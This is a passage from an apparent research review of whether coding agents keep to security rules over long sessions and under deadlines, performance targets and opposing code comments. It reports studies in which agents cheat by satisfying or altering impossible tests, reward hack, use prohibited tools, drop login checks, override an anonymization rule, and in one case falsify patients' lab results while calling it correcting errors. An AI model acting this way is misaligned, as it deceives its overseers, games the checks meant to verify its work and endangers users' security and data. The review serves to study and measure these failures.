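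The decline itself also calls for caution. McMillan noticed it while examining the data and had not planned to test for it, so he recommends an independent replication. The trend was in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and in the second application, which makes a chance result less likely. But every session consisted of a single request, whereas developers often continue a session with new requests until Claude Code has to compact the conversation. A rule to add a comment that does nothing is also a poor substitute for a security rule. An agent might omit a pointless comment more readily than a permission check, or it might include the comment more reliably because adding it requires no reasoning.

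Compliance also declines in tests with many successive requests, although these tests mostly involve conversation rather than code. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models constraints taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns, and continued each conversation for 50 turns. With one constraint, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. With three constraints from the start it fell by 38%, and when the user added them one at a time it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single constraint. Accuracy returned to its original level when a new constraint replaced the old one, so models could still follow a recent instruction in a long conversation.

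Over a long session, agents may follow rules files more consistently than instructions in the conversation. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested coding agents over a series of requests and found that adherence to constraints in the repository's policy files declined significantly less than adherence to those in the user's messages. Agents also had more trouble following a changed constraint than a new one, probably because the old version was still in the context. A developer who changes a security rule during a session may therefore want to start a new session.

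### Flaws that build up over repeated changes

Security can get worse during a session even if the rules don't lose their effect. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o revised ten pieces of C and Java code that scanners and experts had found secure. It revised each piece for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, and no person corrected the code between rounds. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

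| What each request asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Greater efficiency | 124 |
| General improvement | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

Some revisions removed protections. When asked for efficiency, the model dropped a check on the size of a block of memory in the first round. In another case, when asked to "improve" some database code, it simplified the queries and removed the protection against SQL injection.

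Asking for security in every round led to the fewest vulnerabilities but did not eliminate them. The model sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own faulty versions or added layers of protection that didn't work together. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), another experiment with GPT-4o, found that security got worse in 28.6% of revision series even with explicit requests to strengthen it.

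Shukla and colleagues did not include a standing security rule, so their experiments don't show whether such a rule loses its effect over a long session. The model might have introduced the same flaws if each revision had been the first request in a new session. The lower count for security requests doesn't isolate the effect of a reminder either, because requests for new features require more new code, which creates more chances for mistakes. The experiments also used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

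### Do security rules fade?

Rawal and colleagues came closest to testing this. For each task, they gave four models a short security policy that described the likely vulnerability and how to prevent it. The models received three requests, each adding a feature, and the researchers varied where the policy appeared. The table shows how often the final code was both functional and secure, in percent.

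| Where the policy appeared | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.6 | 31.0 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| System prompt | 32.4 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| First request | 33.9 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| Last request | 35.5 | 34.8 | 30.5 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Every request | 32.3 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 31.0 |

If the effect of security guidance weakens over a conversation, the guidance should work better in the last request than earlier. It did for the three OpenAI models, but not for DeepSeek-V3. On average, moving the policy from the first request to the last added 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Moving it from the system prompt to the last request added two points. Both differences are small, and a conversation with three requests leaves little time for the effect to weaken.

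Repeating the policy in every request was no better than giving it once at the end. Some models wrote the correct protection early on, then introduced errors when the repeated policy prompted them to revise it. A tool that repeats a security rule after every step could cause the same problem.

Spreading a task over several requests harmed GPT-5's solutions mostly by making fewer of them work. When GPT-5 received each task in one request, 51.4% of its solutions were working and secure, and 10.9% worked but were vulnerable. With three requests that each added a feature, these rates were 34.9% and 11.9%. Nearly all of the drop in working and secure solutions came from code that no longer worked. Security also suffered, as the secure share of working solutions fell from about 83% to 75%. A benchmark that reports only the rate of working and secure solutions can make a loss of function look like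 a loss of security.

None of this evidence establishes that security rules in a rules file lose influence as the work gets longer. McMillan's results make it plausible that an agent will apply a rule less consistently as it writes more code, and the conversation tests show that instructions can lose influence over many turns. But *MTAC-IFBench* found that rules files lose less influence than user messages do, and Rawal and colleagues found at most a slight advantage for recent security guidance. Dhuri's test with three successive changes could not show whether the rules lost influence, because his agents wrote no genuine flaws even without them.

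A direct test would place the same security-sensitive task early in some sessions and late in others, with and without a security rule, and attack the resulting code. If the late code were less secure both with and without the rule, the cause could be the difficulty of a long job. Only a smaller benefit from the rule late in the session would show that the rule had lost influence. Repeating the test with the rule restated just before the late task would show whether a reminder restores the benefit.

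## Whether task pressure makes agents drop security rules

An agent may follow a security rule in an easy session but drop it when breaking it would help finish the task. Pressure here means anything that makes breaking the rule useful without changing the rule. A coding session can contain several kinds of pressure.

| Source of pressure | Example | How it could displace a security rule |
|---|---|---|
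| Tests that must pass | A test sends a request without logging in | Removing the login check makes the test pass |
| A deadline | "We release in an hour" | The agent skips work that nobody will miss |
| A performance target | "Respond within 50 milliseconds" | Checking permissions takes time, so the agent reuses an old result |
| A user who pushes back | "Stop rejecting my input and make it work" | The newest message contradicts the older rule |
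| Comments in the code | "The gateway already checks this" | The comment gives a reason to treat the rule as unnecessary |

If no test covers a security rule, an agent that drops the rule gets the same test results as one that follows it, or better ones, so the omission is easy to miss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the basic checks but did not achieve the security purpose of the task. In 52 of them, the agent's repair added a vulnerability that the original code didn't have. The study shows that such failures can go unnoticed, but it did not vary task pressure, so it doesn't show whether pressure caused them.

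### Comments that argue against a rule

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a security rule under pressure. Goal drift means an agent gradually moves away from its instructions. The researchers put a rule in an AGENTS.md file and gave the agent 12 programming requests in random order. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about legal penalties. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per condition.

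One rule required the agent to have the authentication service recheck a user's login before every sensitive payment operation. According to the opposing comments, each check took about 150 milliseconds. The researchers also reversed the experiment, using a rule that required speed and comments that favored security.

| Rule in AGENTS.md | Comments argued for | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
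| Check the login again | Speed | Almost always followed the rule |
| Reuse the earlier login check | Security | GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request, while the others rarely did |
| Keep passwords out of the code | Convenience | Mostly followed the rule |
| Put test passwords in the code | Security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the rule more and more often |
| Anonymize user records | More useful data | Grok often broke the rule, while the others almost never did |
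| Send full user records | Privacy | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule |

The comments did change agents' behavior, but mostly when they argued for security or privacy, which is encouraging for developers who write security rules. Similarly, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that even forcefully worded files against defensive checks had no reliable effect. Grok's handling of private data was an exception to this tendency.

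The rules were unusually thorough, though. The file about login checks was about 300 lines long, gave examples for 12 parts of the program, and specifically prohibited skipping a check for performance. Agents might be more likely to drop a one-line rule in an ordinary CLAUDE.md.

The experiment measured whether agents followed the rules, not how secure their code was. For the login rule, a program searched the agent's code for the required function call but didn't check whether the code acted on the result. The researchers did not attack the finished software.

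Violations tended to increase over the 12 requests, especially when the comments opposed the rule. The requests came in random order, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase. But the agents had also read more of the comments by the later requests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long session from the effect of repeated arguments.

### Deadlines and targets outside coding

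Two larger benchmarks tested whether agents break written rules under pressure, but neither measured the security of code. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each job came with two tools that could supposedly complete it. The instructions prohibited one and explained the harm it would do, while the permitted tool always returned an error.

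If the agent did not use the prohibited tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. The researchers tested six kinds of pressure, including deadlines that shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, financial losses, and threats to replace the agent. The senders ranged from automated systems to senior executives.

On average, the models used the prohibited tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any of these messages and in 46.9% by the end. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 3.6% to 12.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7% to 77.8%. All six kinds of pressure had an effect.

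Some of this increase may have come from the extra turns. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message but up to 156 in the whole simulation, and the permitted tool failed throughout. A control group with the same failures and neutral messages would show how much the pressure itself added.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios, each with a job, some legal or ethical limits, and a performance target that the agent couldn't honestly reach. They have since run the scenarios on models from 2026. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting errors.

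As judged by a panel of language models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%. Averaged over the 12 models, the rate was about 34% when the prompt demanded the target and 29% when it only said how much depended on it, so the wording mattered fairly little. Every prompt included a target, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the same agents would break the rules without one.

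In both benchmarks, the agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule. Security rules rarely force that choice. For example, a prepared statement does the same job as an unsafe query with little extra effort. Agents therefore probably break most security rules less often than they broke the rules in these benchmarks. A rule that adds a slow check to every request, in a program with a strict speed target, would be closer to what the benchmarks tested.

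### Tests that an agent cannot honestly pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) put agents under pressure by changing the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by violating the description. The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests and, in most versions of the prompt, to prioritize the description over the tests. The experiment measures cheating rather than insecure code, but it involves real programming and a written prohibition.

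GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real repositories when the researchers changed one expected answer, and on 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests failed raised the average cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect on short, self-contained tasks than on the repository tasks. With a brief instruction to follow the description and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With a stricter instruction to stop and explain any faulty test instead of writing code to satisfy it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the repository tasks, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

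Giving the agents a formal way to stop and ask for human help worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A security rule could include a similar option, such as "if you cannot meet the speed target with the permission check in place, keep the check and report the problem". Zhong and colleagues' results make this promising, but they didn't test it on security rules.

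### Requests for speed, simplicity and new features

Other experiments did measure whether competing demands make code less secure, but without a fixed security rule in the context. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took short tasks that a model had already solved securely, added realistic requirements to each, and tested the new code with attacks.

| Added requirement | Secure solutions that became vulnerable, from the least to the most affected model |
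|---|---|
| A new feature that the model could implement securely | 82% to 86% |
| Better performance, simpler code or similar | 56% to 61% |
| Flexibility or convenience at the expense of security | 92% to 98% |

These rates are upper bounds, because another model had up to three rounds to find requirements that would cause a flaw. With performance or simplicity requirements, roughly 40% of the secure solutions became vulnerable in the first round. When the researchers gave the other three models the performance and simplicity requirements that had worked against DeepSeek-V3.2, only 5% to 16% of the solutions became vulnerable. An ordinary request for fast or simple code probably has an effect closer to these lower figures.

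The requests for performance and simplicity included no instruction to weaken security, and a secure solution was still possible. For Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's own security tests missed more than half of the flaws these requests caused, and the researchers found those only with newly written attacks. A developer with an ordinary set of tests could easily miss such flaws.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested whether security guidance still helps when a request conflicts with good practice, such as a request to store login details locally for convenience. They used scanners and expert review to compare code that eight models wrote with and without the guidance. Guidance helped least in these cases, where the share of vulnerable code fell from 52% to about 40%.

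In up to 19% of the pairs, the code was secure without the guidance and vulnerable with it. These cases may be due to chance rather than the guidance, because the models wrote every answer afresh. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, vulnerability rates of 52% without the guidance and 40% with it would produce about 19% such pairs (0.48 × 0.40). The researchers also reworded the conflicting requests to make them compatible with security, so the 12-point drop in the vulnerability rate doesn't come from the guidance alone.

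No published experiment appears to have kept a written security rule fixed, varied a deadline or performance target, and then attacked the resulting code, so we can only infer whether such pressure makes agents drop security rules. Saebo and colleagues kept a rule fixed but did not attack the resulting code, and Li, Li and colleagues attacked code written without a security rule. A direct test would run the same tasks with and without the rule, and with and without the target, to see whether the rule prevents fewer flaws when the target is present.

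### Why an agent might drop the rule

At least three things could explain why an agent breaks a security rule under task pressure. The model may factor in the rule but give the competing demand more weight. It may stop tracking the rule while it works on the task. Or it may interpret the rule as not applying to the case.

Each explanation implies a different remedy. If the model stops attending to the rule, repeating it just before the relevant step should help. If the model misreads the rule's scope, stating exactly when it applies should help. If the model gives the rule too little weight, neither change should help much, but a test that enforces the rule should, because the agent could no longer finish without following it.

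What a model writes during the task can show that it considered the rule. In one of Saebo and colleagues' runs, Grok acknowledged the rule to anonymize records without exception, then overrode it because of the comments about data quality. This fits the first explanation well.

Models' admissions after the event are weaker evidence. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they could use the prohibited tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. In the study of performance targets, models later rated 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical. These answers show that the models could recognize the violation when asked, but the question itself draws attention to the rule, so a model that had lost track of the rule during the task could give the same answer.

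In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents trip planning and other tasks with written constraints, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would arrive on time. GPT-4o followed 71% of the constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. Stating the constraints prominently and repeatedly did not help GPT-4o, which then followed 51% under high pressure, but it raised the smaller Qwen3-32B from 33% to 41%. Overlooking the rules may therefore explain some of the smaller model's failures but probably not GPT-4o's.

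Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 5 how much each model's reasoning made excuses for breaking a rule. GPT-4o's own reasoning scored 4.6, and the small Qwen3-8B's scored 1.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger models justify their violations while small ones forget the rules. The low score is only indirect evidence of forgetting, since a small model might ignore a rule without explaining why.

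Two results fit the idea that models misread a rule's scope. In a trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5 mini sometimes strayed from its goal, but it followed the goal consistently once the instructions stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. In the study of performance targets, models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article but in 4.5% when preparing a grant application, although the work was nearly the same. The setting apparently affected how strictly they applied the rules.

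In an example from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a model delivered insecure code with the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The model plainly recognized the flaw, but it may have assumed the code was only a demonstration. Adding "this also applies to prototypes and examples" to a security rule would test that explanation. Codex CLI made the opposite mistake in Dhuri's experiment by applying a rule about repeated requests too widely.

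The cause may well differ between models and rules. McMillan found that adherence fell during a session even without added pressure. He recommends hooks, which are small programs that run at set points in an agent's work and can repeat a rule. Repeating a rule would help mainly if the agent was no longer attending to it. He also recommends automatic checks on the finished code, which can catch a violation whatever the cause.

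### Whether stronger models resist better

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models handle these conflicts better. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's general ability and its use of the prohibited tool. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 was the strongest model and cheated the most, while the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Li, Fung and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five model families and rose in four, but only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, compared with a rate of 1.3% for Opus 4.5. A highly capable model can therefore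 resist this kind of pressure, but a newer version doesn't always resist it better than its predecessor.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops in adherence, and Jiang and Tang argue from this that better reasoning makes the problem worse. But these models started from a much higher level. Under high pressure, GPT-4o still followed more of its constraints (55%) than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure (43%). For a developer choosing a model, the level of adherence under pressure matters more than the size of the drop.

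More recent results suggest that some models are getting better at following an explicit prohibition. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how often models cheated on coding tasks they could not solve honestly. Without an instruction against cheating, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. With the instruction, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, so the rule reduced cheating more than twice as much in the newer model. In a similar test of operating a computer through its screen, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.
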